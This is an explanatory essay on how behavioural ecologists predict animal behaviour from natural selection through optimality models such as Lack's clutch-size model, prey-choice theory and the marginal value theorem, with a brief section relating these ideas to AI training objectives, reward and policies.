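# Predicting Behavior from Natural Selection: Optimality Models, the Adaptationism Debate and Their Lessons for AI Motivations

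## How biologists predict behavior from natural selection

Through natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior contributes to survival and reproduction, use this to predict how animals will behave. They work out which of the behaviors available to an animal would lead to the most descendants, then check how closely real animals match the prediction. The method raises the more general question of what we can predict about the things a process produces if we know what it selects for.

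### Selection and fitness

Selection can only shape a behavior under certain conditions. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, list four assumptions behind any explanation of this kind:

- The animal's ancestors faced much the same situation as the one under study.
- Individuals inherit the behavior, at least in part, through their genes.
- Past members of the population differed genetically in how they behaved.
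- Those differences affected how many surviving offspring an individual left.

When all four conditions hold, individuals with high fitness tend to take over the population. When one fails, the prediction becomes unreliable. If no ancestor ever carried a gene for some useful behavior, selection could not have favored it. And if the environment changed recently, the animal's behavior may still suit the old one.

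Fitness here means the number of offspring, or gene copies, that an individual with a given trait is expected to contribute to later generations, compared with individuals that have the alternative traits in the population. Because it is an expected value, it doesn't depend on one individual's luck, so a bird killed by lightning was no less fit than a surviving neighbor with the same traits. Fitness is also relative, so a trait that yields three surviving offspring will spread if the alternatives yield two but decline if they yield four.

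For many purposes, a biologist can measure fitness by counting the surviving offspring an individual produces over its life. McNamara and colleagues describe several situations where this count is misleading. In a growing population, early offspring contribute more to fitness than late ones because they start breeding sooner. Offspring also differ in their prospects. For example, a high-ranking hyena's daughters tend to take on a rank like hers. An animal can also spread its genes by helping relatives that carry copies of them.

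The average number of offspring is usually a good enough approximation to what selection favors, but it can fail when a bad year affects every individual at once. Imagine an animal that breeds once, at one year old, and then dies, leaving either four offspring or none with equal probability. The average is two, so if each individual's luck is independent, a large population doubles every year. If the weather instead determines the outcome for all of them together, the population quadruples in each good year until the first bad year wipes it out. It is certain to die out eventually, even though the average number of offspring is still two.

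### What a behavior is for and what produces it

A vole tends to stay near cover when a hawk is overhead. One explanation is that the vole is frightened of the hawk. Another is that voles which avoid hawks live longer and leave more young than those that don't. Both can be true, because the first explains what causes the behavior in the moment and the second explains why it evolved.

In 1963, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four problems in the study of behavior: what mechanism causes it, how it develops over an animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. Biologists now usually call answers to the first two *proximate* explanations and answers to the last two *ultimate* explanations. Fear is a proximate explanation of the vole's caution, and the advantage of escaping hawks is an ultimate one.

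Predictions from natural selection start from ultimate explanations. They concern what an animal will do and leave open much of how it does it. A vole that feels fear and a vole with a simple reflex against moving shadows might behave identically on most days but differently in unusual circumstances. McNamara and colleagues mention birds that often prefer the largest egg when choosing which to incubate. This preference probably serves them well in the wild, but under artificial conditions it can lead a bird to sit on an object too large to be an egg. McNamara and colleagues therefore hold that anyone who wants to predict behavior from optimality should observe it in the environment where it evolved.

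### The parts of an optimality model

Until the last decades of the twentieth century, biologists mostly explained the function of a behavior in words. An optimality model instead calculates which available behavior maximizes a stated measure of success under stated limits. In *Foraging theory*, Stephens and Krebs (1986) divided the assumptions of such a model into those about the decision, the currency and the constraints, and most of the field uses some version of that division.

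The decision part defines the *strategy set*, the behaviors the animal can choose among in the model. The *currency* is the measurable quantity that the animal is assumed to maximize, as a stand-in for fitness. A *constraint* is a limit on which behaviors or body forms are possible, or on how their payoffs arise. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lays out the basic model of which prey to eat. In this model, the strategy set consists of the probabilities of attacking each type of prey on meeting it, and the currency is the long-term average rate of energy gain. One constraint is that the animal cannot search for prey while handling prey. The biologist then predicts that the animal will use the strategy that scores highest in the currency.

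The vole can serve again. It may stay under cover or come out for a piece of food, and coming out carries some risk of death. Food and death look hard to compare, so McNamara and colleagues convert both into expected future offspring, a quantity they call reproductive value. Write *V* for the vole's reproductive value if it comes out, eats and survives, *W* for its value if it stays put, and *z* for the probability that a predator kills it in the open. Coming out yields (1 − *z*)*V* on average, so the vole should come out when

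(1 − *z*)*V* > *W*, or equivalently *V* − *W* > *zV*.

The left side of the second inequality is the food's value in future offspring. The right side is the chance of death times the future offspring lost by dying.

Suppose coming out to eat carries a 10 percent risk of death (all the numbers here are invented). A hungry vole can expect 2 future offspring if it stays under cover and 3 if it eats and survives. Coming out gives it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it should take the risk. A well-fed vole can expect 4 if it stays and 4.2 if it eats and survives. Coming out gives it only 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.78, so it should stay. In many realistic cases, the vole should come out when its energy reserves are below a threshold, which falls as the danger rises. The prediction is therefore a rule connecting the animal's state to its action, which biologists in the field generally call a *strategy*.

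Rules of this kind can produce patterns that nobody put into the model. In an earlier model that McNamara and colleagues describe, a male bird divides the day between feeding and singing for a mate, and rests at night. Its food supply is unpredictable, so under the best rule it builds up reserves well before dusk and then sings until dark. The energy it burns overnight is also unpredictable, so it stores extra, and on most mornings it wakes with reserves to spare and sings until the surplus is gone. This produces a chorus at dusk and another at dawn, even though the model contains no assumption that females are easier to attract or food is scarcer at those hours.

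This is a reason to do the mathematics. It does not establish that real birds sing at dawn for the reason the model gives, since other models might predict the same pattern. When the best choice also depends on what other animals do, biologists need game theory to calculate it.

### Lack's clutch

In the 1940s, the English ornithologist David Lack developed one of the first optimality models of animal behavior to explain why birds of a given species lay the number of eggs they do. Biologists before him thought that clutch size tracked mortality, with species in dangerous environments laying more eggs to keep their numbers up (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016, *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*). Lack objected that selection acts on individuals, so a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could successfully raise will leave fewer offspring than its neighbors,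 whatever the species needs. He proposed that clutch size matches the largest number of young that parents can, on average, feed.

A toy version shows how the reasoning works. The strategy set is the number of eggs, *n*. The constraint is the food supply: the more chicks in the nest, the less each one gets. Suppose that each chick survives with probability 1 − 0.1*n*. The currency is the number of chicks that live to leave the nest, or fledglings, which comes to

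*n*(1 − 0.1*n*).

This rises at first, because extra eggs mean extra chicks, and later falls, because the chicks starve each other. It peaks at five eggs.

The calculation so far assumes that raising a brood doesn't affect the parent's later reproduction. Suppose instead that each egg reduces the parent's future fledglings by 0.2, because raising a larger brood leaves it weaker for later seasons. The quantity to maximize becomes *n*(1 − 0.1*n*) − 0.2*n*, and the peak moves to four eggs.

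| Eggs | Chance that each chick survives | Fledglings this season | Fledglings after subtracting future losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The bird and its food supply are the same in both calculations. Changing the currency alone moves the prediction from five eggs to four, because counting only this season's fledglings leaves out the harm to the parent. A biologist who used the seasonal currency and saw birds laying four eggs each would conclude that they were falling short of the optimum.

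The shift follows a general rule. In *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026) explain that the best level of parental effort is where the slopes of two curves, current offspring and expected future offspring, sum to zero. Below that level, a little more effort adds more current offspring than it loses in expected future offspring. If both curves were straight lines, the best effort would generally be all or nothing, and intermediate clutches would need some other explanation.

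The table also illustrates a *local optimum*, the best of the variants within reach. Suppose a population lays two eggs, and mutations add or remove one egg at a time. Under the lifetime currency, each added egg is an improvement until the clutch reaches four, so selection can get there. Now suppose that a bird with a much larger crop (the pouch in which many birds carry food) could raise ten chicks, but a slightly larger crop would only slow it down. Ten chicks would be better than anything in the table, but selection would still keep the population at small crops and four eggs, because every small change makes things worse. A biologist who predicted ten would have included a strategy in the set that selection could not reach.

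A more awkward problem is that modelers can adjust the cost to the parent to fit the observed clutch size. If the birds lay three eggs, a cost of 0.4 per egg makes the model predict three. A model with a freely adjustable number can fit almost any clutch size, a worry that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised throughout their 1979 critique of adaptive explanations. The cost has to be estimated from evidence other than the clutch size it is meant to explain.

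Lack's answer was to experiment by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If the seasonal model is right, unaltered broods should on average produce more survivors than enlarged or reduced ones. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report mixed results from the many studies that followed. Some results matched Lack's prediction, but in other studies the enlarged broods did best, or even the reduced ones. Results for kestrels fit the lifetime version well. Enlarged broods yielded more surviving young, but the parents survived less well and their total lifetime fitness fell.

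Kestrels may not be typical, though. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, pooled 58 estimates from brood experiments on birds and 20 from observations of natural clutches. Adding chicks to a nest lowered the parents' survival, but birds that naturally laid large clutches survived better, presumably because birds in good condition can both lay more eggs and survive well. Someone relying only on the observations would have wrongly concluded that raising more chicks improves survival.

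They estimated from the experiments that each extra chick cut a parent's odds of surviving the year by only about 5 percent, with an uncertainty range that included no effect. They then projected that cost over a lifetime and found that birds laying somewhat more eggs than their species' average would gain slightly in fitness. Taken at face value, this result means that birds lay fewer eggs than the cost to parental survival can explain. But the result is uncertain, because when they tried a cost of about 15 percent, near the pessimistic end of their range, extra eggs lowered fitness in almost every case. Other costs could also limit how many eggs birds lay. Jackdaws, for instance, showed a cost when researchers enlarged their broods year after year, though that study lacked a comparison group whose broods were enlarged only once.

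The theory has been better at predicting the direction of parents' response to a changed brood size than how that response differs between species. McKinnon and colleagues gathered 313 estimates from 62 brood-size experiments on 31 bird species. Parents worked harder for enlarged broods and less hard for reduced ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that long-lived species, which have more future breeding to protect, should respond less to extra chicks, but adult survival explained little if any of the variation between species. It is hard to know how much this counts against the theory, since adding chicks to a nest may also change other things, such as how much danger from predators the parents perceive.

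### The same question about AI training

AI researchers ask a version of the biologists' question about the systems that developers train. A trained AI system's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions, the counterpart of a strategy in the vole model. A chess program's policy maps a board position to a move, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to the next piece of text.

*Reward* is a number that a training process computes to score a system's behavior. For a system that writes code, it might be the number of tests the code passes. The training process uses the reward to adjust the system, making high-scoring behavior more likely.

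The *training objective* is the quantity that the training process as a whole is meant to increase or decrease, such as the average reward over all the training tasks. Developers write it down in advance, whereas a biologist has to work out what counted as success for an animal's ancestors. Developers want to know how much they can predict from the objective about the trained policy and whatever inside the system drives it.

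## Which food an animal should take

Feeding is convenient for testing optimality models because researchers can measure the energy in a food item and time how long an animal takes to eat it. One of the first questions modelers asked was whether an animal that finds a poor food item should eat it or keep looking for something better.

Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka published a model of which prey a predator should take in 1966, alongside a related paper by J. M. Emlen. According to Pianka's later summary in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1988), a predator should pass up inferior prey only if it will probably find something better in the time it would take to catch and eat that prey. Its diet should therefore be broad when food is scarce and narrow when food is abundant. In the 1970s, the ecologist Eric Charnov developed a version for predators that meet their prey at random, and most later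 tests build on it.

### The prey-choice model

Suppose a predator hunts two types of prey and cannot search while it is handling an item, which means pursuing, killing and eating it. Three quantities describe each type:

- The *encounter rate*, λ, is the number of items the predator meets per second of searching.
- The *energy*, *E*, is what the predator gains from one item, after subtracting the energy it spends on handling.
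- The *handling time*, *h*, is how many seconds one item takes.

Biologists call *E*/*h* the *profitability* of a prey type. Let prey 1 be the more profitable type, and consider a specialist that eats nothing else. In *S* seconds of searching, it meets λ₁*S* items, gains λ₁*SE*₁ joules from them and spends λ₁*Sh*₁ seconds handling them. Its total time is *S* + λ₁*Sh*₁. Dividing the energy by the total time cancels the *S* and gives the specialist's long-term rate of gain:

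*R*₁ = λ₁*E*₁ / (1 + λ₁*h*₁).

Now the specialist comes across an item of prey 2. Eating it would yield *E*₂ joules and take *h*₂ seconds. In the same time, the predator could expect to earn *R*₁*h*₂ joules by carrying on as before. It should eat the item if *E*₂ is the larger amount, or equivalently if

*E*₂/*h*₂ > λ₁*E*₁ / (1 + λ₁*h*₁).

Take invented numbers, with prey 1 worth 100 joules, prey 2 worth 30, and a handling time of 10 seconds for each. Prey 2 then has a profitability of 3 joules per second. If the predator meets prey 1 at a rate of 0.05 per second, or once every 20 seconds of searching, the specialist earns 5/1.5 = 3.33 joules per second and should ignore prey 2. If it meets prey 1 only once every 50 seconds, a rate of 0.02, the specialist earns 2/1.2 = 1.67 and should start eating prey 2. The switch comes where the two sides of the inequality are equal:

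λ₁ = *E*₂ / (*E*₁*h*₂ − *E*₂*h*₁) = 30/700 ≈ 0.043,

which is about one item of prey 1 every 23 seconds.

The encounter rate with prey 2 does not appear anywhere in this condition. However common the poorer prey becomes, its abundance should make no difference to whether the predator eats it. This is surprising, since one might expect an animal surrounded by mediocre food to settle for it. The reason is clearer from the rate that a predator earns by eating both types:

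(λ₁*E*₁ + λ₂*E*₂) / (1 + λ₁*h*₁ + λ₂*h*₂).

This is a weighted average of the specialist's rate, *R*₁, and the profitability of prey 2. A higher λ₂ moves the average closer to prey 2's profitability, 3 joules per second. That raises the rate for a predator that would otherwise gain 1.67 joules per second and lowers it for one that would otherwise gain 3.33.

| Encounters per second with prey 2 | Joules per second from eating both, when the specialist earns 3.33 | Joules per second from eating both, when the specialist earns 1.67 |
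|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 3.20 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 2.86 |

By the same reasoning, the predator should eat either all or none of the prey 2 it meets, except exactly at the switch point, where every choice gives the same rate. Biologists call this the *zero-one rule*, because the best probability of attack is either zero or one. Eating only half of the prey 2 has the same effect on the predator's rate as halving λ₂, so the result lies between the rates for eating none and eating all. With more than two prey types, the predator should rank them by profitability and add them to its diet in that order, stopping when the next type's profitability is lower than the rate it already gets.

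These predictions assume that the predator meets items one at a time, recognizes each type immediately, loses nothing by passing an item up and already knows the encounter rates. Changing an assumption can change the prediction. The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* mentions the case of a predator that meets several items simultaneously, where profitability may no longer be the right guide. Suppose the predator can gain 1 joule per second elsewhere and must choose between an item worth 100 joules that takes 10 seconds to handle and one worth 120 joules that takes 20. The first is more profitable. But after subtracting what the predator could have gained elsewhere in that time, the first leaves 90 joules and the second 100, so it should take the second.

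### Tests on great tits and sunfish

In an early test, Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, found that a praying mantis behaved as his model predicted, but he warned that the match did not rule out several other explanations. Efficient use of energy might be only one of the factors that had shaped how the mantis hunts.

In the best-known test, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, presented five captive great tits, which are small woodland songbirds, with profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm on a conveyor belt. This let the experimenters set the encounter rate for each type separately. When both types were scarce, the birds took them without selecting. When the profitable type came by more often, the birds became selective against the unprofitable type no matter how often they met it, which matched the model's strangest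 prediction. The results fit the zero-one rule less well, because the birds became selective gradually, whereas the model predicts a single step.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with the two prey types in random order, so that the birds could not predict which would come next. In 95 percent of cases, the birds ate the profitable prey when they met it. The model also predicts that they will always attack the poorer prey when profitable prey is scarcer than the threshold. Their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from this in 77 percent of cases. Above the threshold, their behavior differed from always attacking in 67 percent of cases, but no bird completely stopped attacking the poorer prey.

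The last two percentages are weaker support than they may seem. A bird that skips a few items can be hard to distinguish statistically from one that attacks everything, and a bird that clearly differs from that pattern may still eat much of the prey it should ignore. In an interview about the original experiment (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*), John Krebs said he had no reason to doubt its results, but he acknowledged that Berec and colleagues had been unable to repeat them in full. He also said other researchers had since corrected the theory.

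Earl Werner and Donald Hall ran the other classic test in 1974, with bluegill sunfish eating water fleas of different sizes. Oxford University Press's *Animation 37.2 Foraging Behavior* presents a version of the experiment with three sizes. The fish were expected to take every water flea they met when all sizes were scarce and to concentrate on the large ones when those were abundant, and they broadly did.

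But it is harder to know which prey a fish has encountered than which have passed a bird on a belt. A fish can see a large water flea from farther away than a small one, so it will eat a disproportionate number of large ones even if it attacks everything it sees. Wetterer (1985) contrasted this explanation with another, in which the fish pursues whichever prey looks largest at that moment. Visibility alone doesn't easily explain why the fish became choosier as food became denser, since large prey are easier to see at any density. The second explanation could, because a fish in dense food will more often have several water fleas in view at once, and the largest-looking one will more often be a large one. A fish that pursues the largest-looking prey might therefore match the prey-choice model in an aquarium without responding to energy or handling time.

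### Why animals eat some of the poorer prey

The gradual change in the great tits is typical. Animals commonly show *partial preferences*, attacking a prey type on some encounters and ignoring it on others. Stephens reports that tests have consistently contradicted the zero-one rule.

One reason is that the model predicts absolute preferences only if an animal's choices never vary from one occasion to the next. Near the switch point, such variation also reduces food intake only slightly. In the example above, with prey 1 at 0.05 encounters per second and prey 2 at 0.1, a predator that wrongly eats half of the prey 2 it meets gains 3.25 joules per second instead of 3.33. Selection against a 2.5 percent loss of food may be weak, especially if a more exact decision rule would need a larger brain or more time.

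Krebs and colleagues suggested that their birds were sampling. In the model, the predator has full knowledge of its surroundings, but a real bird has to learn what is available, and it might eat a poor item now and then to check whether its value has changed. Sampling loses the bird some energy in the short run but could make up for the loss if conditions shift.

An animal may also confuse the two types of prey. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treated camouflaged prey as a signal detection problem, in which a bird must decide whether to attack an object before it can be sure what it is. In their model, the best probability of attack can lie anywhere between zero and one, depending on the relative abundance of the two types. The poorer type's abundance therefore matters again, because it changes the odds that an ambiguous object is worth attacking. When the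 experimenters changed the mixture, great tits adjusted their attacks in the predicted direction, but with a delay. Their behavior best suited the average conditions over many hours, reaching back into the previous day.

Partial preferences can appear in the pooled choices of predators even when each one follows the zero-one rule exactly. *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000) simulates predators that know only the prey densities nearby. Each accepts poor prey in sparse spots and refuses it in rich ones. As prey becomes more abundant overall, rich spots become more common, so the average probability of accepting poor prey falls gradually.

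Křivan (2010), in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging*, found that partial preferences can also arise when predators deplete their food. If every predator ignores the poor prey, they may eat so much of the good prey that its density falls below the switch point, and a predator that accepts both types then does better than one that specializes. If every predator accepts both, they spend more time handling poor prey, the good prey recovers, and specializing becomes the better strategy again. At intermediate numbers of predators, the population can settle at a partial preference that no rare alternative can beat. This can't explain the great tits' partial preferences, because the experimenters controlled the supply of prey on the belt and a bird's feeding did not reduce it.

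With so many explanations available, a researcher could easily excuse any failure of the zero-one rule after the fact. Krebs and colleagues wrote that they could not distinguish mistakes from deliberate sampling without a specific model of sampling. But the explanations lead to different predictions that an experimenter could test. Making the prey easier to tell apart should reduce confusion but not change a bird's reasons for sampling. Keeping the food supply constant for days should eventually make sampling less worthwhile.

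### Where the model succeeds and fails

The prediction that animals prefer the more profitable prey has done much better. Stephens cites a tabulation by Russell Gray, a severe critic of foraging theory, in which over 75 percent of the relevant studies supported it. Gray considered the prediction trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener replied that it had not been obvious before foraging theory, when ecologists mainly argued over whether animals were selective at all. Studies of whether the poorer prey's own abundance affects the animal's choice have had mixed results, although Stephens thought the better ones tended to support the model.

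The models' predictions rarely match the observed numbers exactly. Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies of prey choice and of the related problem of when to leave a patch of food, and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits. About 64 percent of the studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions, so the success rate among those that did was higher than 11 in 125. Even so, the evidence that the model predicts the direction of an animal's choices is far stronger than the evidence that it predicts exact numbers.

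Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of the theory in *Optimal diet theory: when does it work, and when and why does it fail?* (2001). In the clearest contrast, the theory generally did well for animals that eat immobile food, such as seeds or mussels, but often failed for those that hunt moving prey.

Their explanation was that a predator's diet depends on which prey it encounters, attacks and catches, and the theory is mainly about which prey it attacks. Mussels don't run away, so a crab's choices largely determine what it eats. When prey can move, differences in how often the predator meets and catches each type can matter more than its choices. Suppose a fish meets two types of prey equally often and always attacks both, but catches 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other. Nine-tenths of the prey in its stomach will be of the first type, even though the fish has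 shown no preference.

A modeler can account for escapes by replacing the energy in an item with the average gain per attack, and handling time with the average time an attack takes. This becomes difficult when prey respond to the predator, because a failed attack may alert nearby animals and make them harder to catch. The value of attacking one item then depends on what the predator did before. Lima and colleagues (2003) modeled prey that react in this way and found that predators should then have broader diets and show partial preferences.

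Some failures involve the currency, the quantity the model assumes the animal maximizes. Redshank, wading birds that feed on mudflats, often choose a small crustacean called *Corophium* over worms that would give them energy faster. In *The Energetics of Foraging by Redshank, Tringa totanus*, Goss-Custard (1979) judged it unlikely that the birds needed some nutrient in *Corophium*. The birds therefore violate the model's most reliable prediction, and adding a nutrient requirement to the model probably wouldn't explain why.

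A predator with a broad diet may still be following the model. DeLong (2021) suggested that most predators may eat many kinds of prey because prey is scarce most of the time. If so, observations in ordinary conditions will rarely distinguish a predator that follows the model from one that eats whatever it can catch. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch the same animals when good prey is plentiful and see whether they start to refuse poorer prey.

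## When an animal should leave a patch of food

The prey-choice model is about whether an animal should take an item of food. Many animals find their food in clumps, such as berry bushes or clusters of flowers, which biologists call *patches*. These animals must also decide when to leave a patch. As an animal feeds in a patch, it uses up the food and gains energy more and more slowly. At some point it should leave the remaining food and travel to a fresh patch, even though it will gain no energy on the way.

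In 1976, Charnov published a rule for when to leave a patch, called the *marginal value theorem*. To maximize its long-term rate of energy gain, an animal should leave when its current rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including time spent traveling between patches.

### Deriving the theorem

Suppose all the patches in a habitat are alike. Let *F*(*t*) be the energy an animal has gained after *t* seconds in a patch, and let *T* be the time it takes to travel to the next one. Each round of travelling and feeding takes *T* + *t* seconds, so the animal's long-term rate of gain is

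*R*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*).

If the animal stays a moment longer, it gains energy at the rate *F*′(*t*), the slope of the gain curve at that point. This is the *marginal* rate, meaning the rate for the next small addition. While the marginal rate is above the average, staying pulls the average up. Once it is below, staying pulls the average down. The best time to leave is therefore when the two are equal:

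*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*).

Take an invented patch that holds 60 joules, from which the animal has gained

*F*(*t*) = 60*t* / (*t* + 10)

joules after *t* seconds. It gets half the food in the first 10 seconds, and the rest comes ever more slowly. The marginal rate is 600/(*t* + 10)², so the animal should leave when

600 / (*t* + 10)² = 60*t* / [(*t* + 10)(*T* + *t*)].

Clearing the fractions gives 10(*T* + *t*) = *t*(*t* + 10). The 10*t* terms cancel, leaving *t*² = 10*T*. The best length of stay is therefore *t* = √(10*T*), where *T* is the travel time.

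| Travel time (seconds) | Best stay (seconds) | Joules gained per patch | Marginal rate on leaving | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 30 | 45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With a 40-second trip, an animal that stays 20 seconds in the patch gains 60 × 20/30 = 40 joules in a 60-second round, an average of 0.67 joules per second. Its marginal rate after 20 seconds is 600/30², also 0.67 joules per second.

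The best stay increases with travel time, but a trip nine times as long only triples it. The 60 joules dropped out of the calculation, so doubling the food in every patch would not change when the animal should leave. Staying would gain the animal twice as much, but moving on would too. Doubling the food makes no difference for any other gain curve either, as long as all the patches are alike.

When patches differ, the animal should leave each one when its marginal rate there falls to its average rate across the habitat. Suppose half the patches hold 60 joules and half hold 120, with the same shape of gain curve and a 40-second trip. The best stays are then about 14 seconds in the poorer patches and 24 in the richer ones, and the animal leaves both kinds when its marginal rate falls to 1.01 joules per second. The poorer patches are the same as before, but the best stay in them has fallen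 from 20 seconds to 14 because the animal can now move on to richer ones. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, proved in general that improving one type of patch shortens the best stay in every other type.

They also corrected a prediction that researchers often attribute to the theorem, that animals should always stay longer in better patches. How long an animal should stay depends on what makes the patch better. If the food is the same but easier to extract, the animal may leave the better patch sooner. To test the theorem, researchers therefore have to know the gain curve, not just which patches are good.

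### Great tits, starlings and dung flies

In 1977, Richard Cowie tested the theorem on great tits in an aviary with artificial trees. All the patches started with the same amount of food, and Cowie varied how long the birds took to travel between them. According to *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions*, the birds' average stay increased with average travel time along the kind of curve the theorem predicts. Individual visits varied a good deal. Nonacs (2001) reviewed the quantitative tests in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* and noted that Cowie's birds sometimes left too early but more often left too late.

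In a study published in 1984, Alex Kacelnik worked with wild starlings that were collecting food for their chicks. His patch was a feeder that delivered mealworms at a declining rate, which let him control the gain curve, much as the conveyor belt had let Krebs and colleagues control encounter rates. The birds' visits varied widely in length, and the birds stayed too long more often than they left too early. The results fit best when Kacelnik assumed that the birds maximized the energy available for the chicks' growth. As with Lack's clutches, the choice of currency affected how close to optimal the birds appeared.

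Starlings feeding without an experimenter's help also stay longer at feeding places that are farther from the nest. Angerbjörn, Hammarskiöld and Hynge (1984) found this in *Effects of distance in central place foraging in Starlings* by watching parents at their nests and feeding places.

But this pattern is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. In a later experiment, reported in *Central place foraging*, Cuthill and Kacelnik gave wild parent starlings feeders that delivered prey at a constant rate. Because each mealworm came as quickly as the last, the theorem predicts that the birds should take a full load at any distance. They still took larger loads from more distant feeders. Something other than diminishing returns must have caused this, and it could also affect load size when returns do diminish.

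Geoffrey Parker applied the same reasoning to mating in dung flies. Here the patch is a female, the gain is the share of her eggs that the male fertilizes, and the travel time is the time he needs to find another female. The longer he copulates, the less each extra minute adds. In Parker's 1978 account, males stopped on average 14 percent sooner than predicted. Nonacs notes that Parker gave no range of values, so it's hard to know how many males came close to the prediction. Charnov and Parker later found that larger males transferred sperm proportionally faster and copulated for less time, as the theorem predicts for an animal whose gain curve levels off sooner.

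### Animals usually stay too long

Nonacs sorted the quantitative tests by how the animals' average stay compared with the prediction:

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Consistent with the prediction | 3 |
| Mostly stayed too long | 19 |
| Mostly left too early | 2 |
| Erred in both directions about equally | 2 |
| Inconsistent with the prediction, direction unknown | 7 |

He could judge the direction of any error in 26 studies, which are in the first four rows. Behavior departed from the prediction in 23 of them. The seven studies in the remaining rows could not be fully consistent with the theorem either. In one, tree sparrows spent the same average time in patches of five different qualities. In others, starlings and pigeons adjusted their stays to the latest trip, although under the theorem only the average trip should have mattered.

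The 19 cases of overstaying range from slight to severe. Horned lizards feeding at ant colonies stayed only a little longer than predicted on average, and guinea pigs met the prediction in 12 trials and overstayed in 6. Bluegill sunfish stayed 4 to 157 percent longer than predicted. Most studies included both visits that were too short and visits that were too long, so Nonacs classified them by their general trend. He did not check the assumptions and calculations in the original papers.

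If animals aimed to stay in a patch for the best length of time and made random errors, about as many studies should find early departures as late ones. Of the 21 studies that found mostly one or the other, 19 found late departures. If both were equally likely and the studies were independent, 19 or more would find late departures only about once in 9,000 such sets of studies. The studies weren't fully independent, since several used the same species and similar equipment, but random error alone is still a poor explanation. Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something that matters to the animals.

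Researchers may also see overstaying across many studies because they tend to underestimate the time or energy an animal spends on travel. In the example above, someone who measured a 40-second trip as 30 seconds would predict a stay of about 17 seconds, and would conclude that an animal leaving at the true optimum of 20 seconds had overstayed. This error is less likely in laboratory experiments where a machine sets the travel time, but animals overstay in many of those too.

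The error also seems to be mainly in the overall length of stays. *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging* (2020) reports an experiment in which people responded to patch quality and to the richness of the environment in the predicted directions, but every participant was biased toward staying. On average, they left 8 seconds later than the theorem predicts. Earlier research had found that choices could be close to optimal after subtracting this constant bias. The theorem could therefore predict well how behavior changes between two environments, even if it gets the leaving time wrong in both.

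### Predators and energy reserves

The theorem assumes that animals maximize only their rate of energy gain. Nonacs built a model in which animals also have to avoid starving and being eaten. The best decision then depends on the animal's energy reserves, as it did for the vole, which makes its behavior *state-dependent*.

In his simulation, an animal carries up to 50 units of energy and dies if it runs out. It burns one unit per time step and gains five from each prey item. Every patch has 20 hiding places, with prey in 12, 8 or 4 of them, and the animal searches one place at random in each step. Predators lie in wait in some patches. In the standard version, an animal has a 10 percent chance of dying in its first step in a patch, but the risk falls the longer it stays, because an animal that has survived for a while is probably in a patch without a predator. Moving to another patch uses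 one extra unit of energy and adds a 5 percent risk of death.

Nonacs found the best strategy with *stochastic dynamic programming*, which works backward from the last of 250 steps. At step 250, the computer compares staying with leaving for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and current danger. This gives the value of each situation at that step, which the computer uses to find the best decisions at step 249, and so on. Nonacs used the decisions that the computer reached once they stopped changing from one step to the next. He did this for three currencies: long-term survival, food delivered to offspring, and mating opportunities.

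The danger gives an animal a strong reason to stay. By its eleventh step in a patch, its risk of death has dropped to about 1.4 percent per step. If it moves, the journey and the first step in a new patch carry a combined risk of 14.5 percent. Staying a few more steps in a nearly empty patch may be well worth the food it misses by not moving.

Nonacs then simulated 20,000 animals that followed the best state-dependent strategy and compared them with animals that followed the marginal value theorem. This table gives the fitness of the theorem's followers as a percentage of what the state-dependent animals achieved:

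| Conditions | Survival | Feeding offspring | Finding mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger falls as the animal stays in a patch | 21 | 78 | 45 |
| Danger in a patch is constant | 78 | 96 | 84 |
| Conditions close to the theorem's assumptions | 98 | 99 | 91 |

The state-dependent animals were bound to do at least as well as those that followed the theorem, because the computer had picked their strategy for its fitness. The theorem's followers did well when the world resembled the theorem's assumptions and badly when staying put made an animal safer. Under all the conditions he tried, the state-dependent animals did better by staying longer than the theorem predicts in at least some kinds of patch. Most real animals also stay longer than it predicts.

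Some of the theorem's qualitative predictions also failed in the simulation. The theorem predicts that animals should deplete every patch further before leaving when travel between patches is more demanding. But when the state-dependent animals were maximizing survival or mating, they left slightly more prey in the best patches as travel became more demanding. A biologist who saw this in the field might conclude that the animals were foraging badly, even though they were using the best strategy available.

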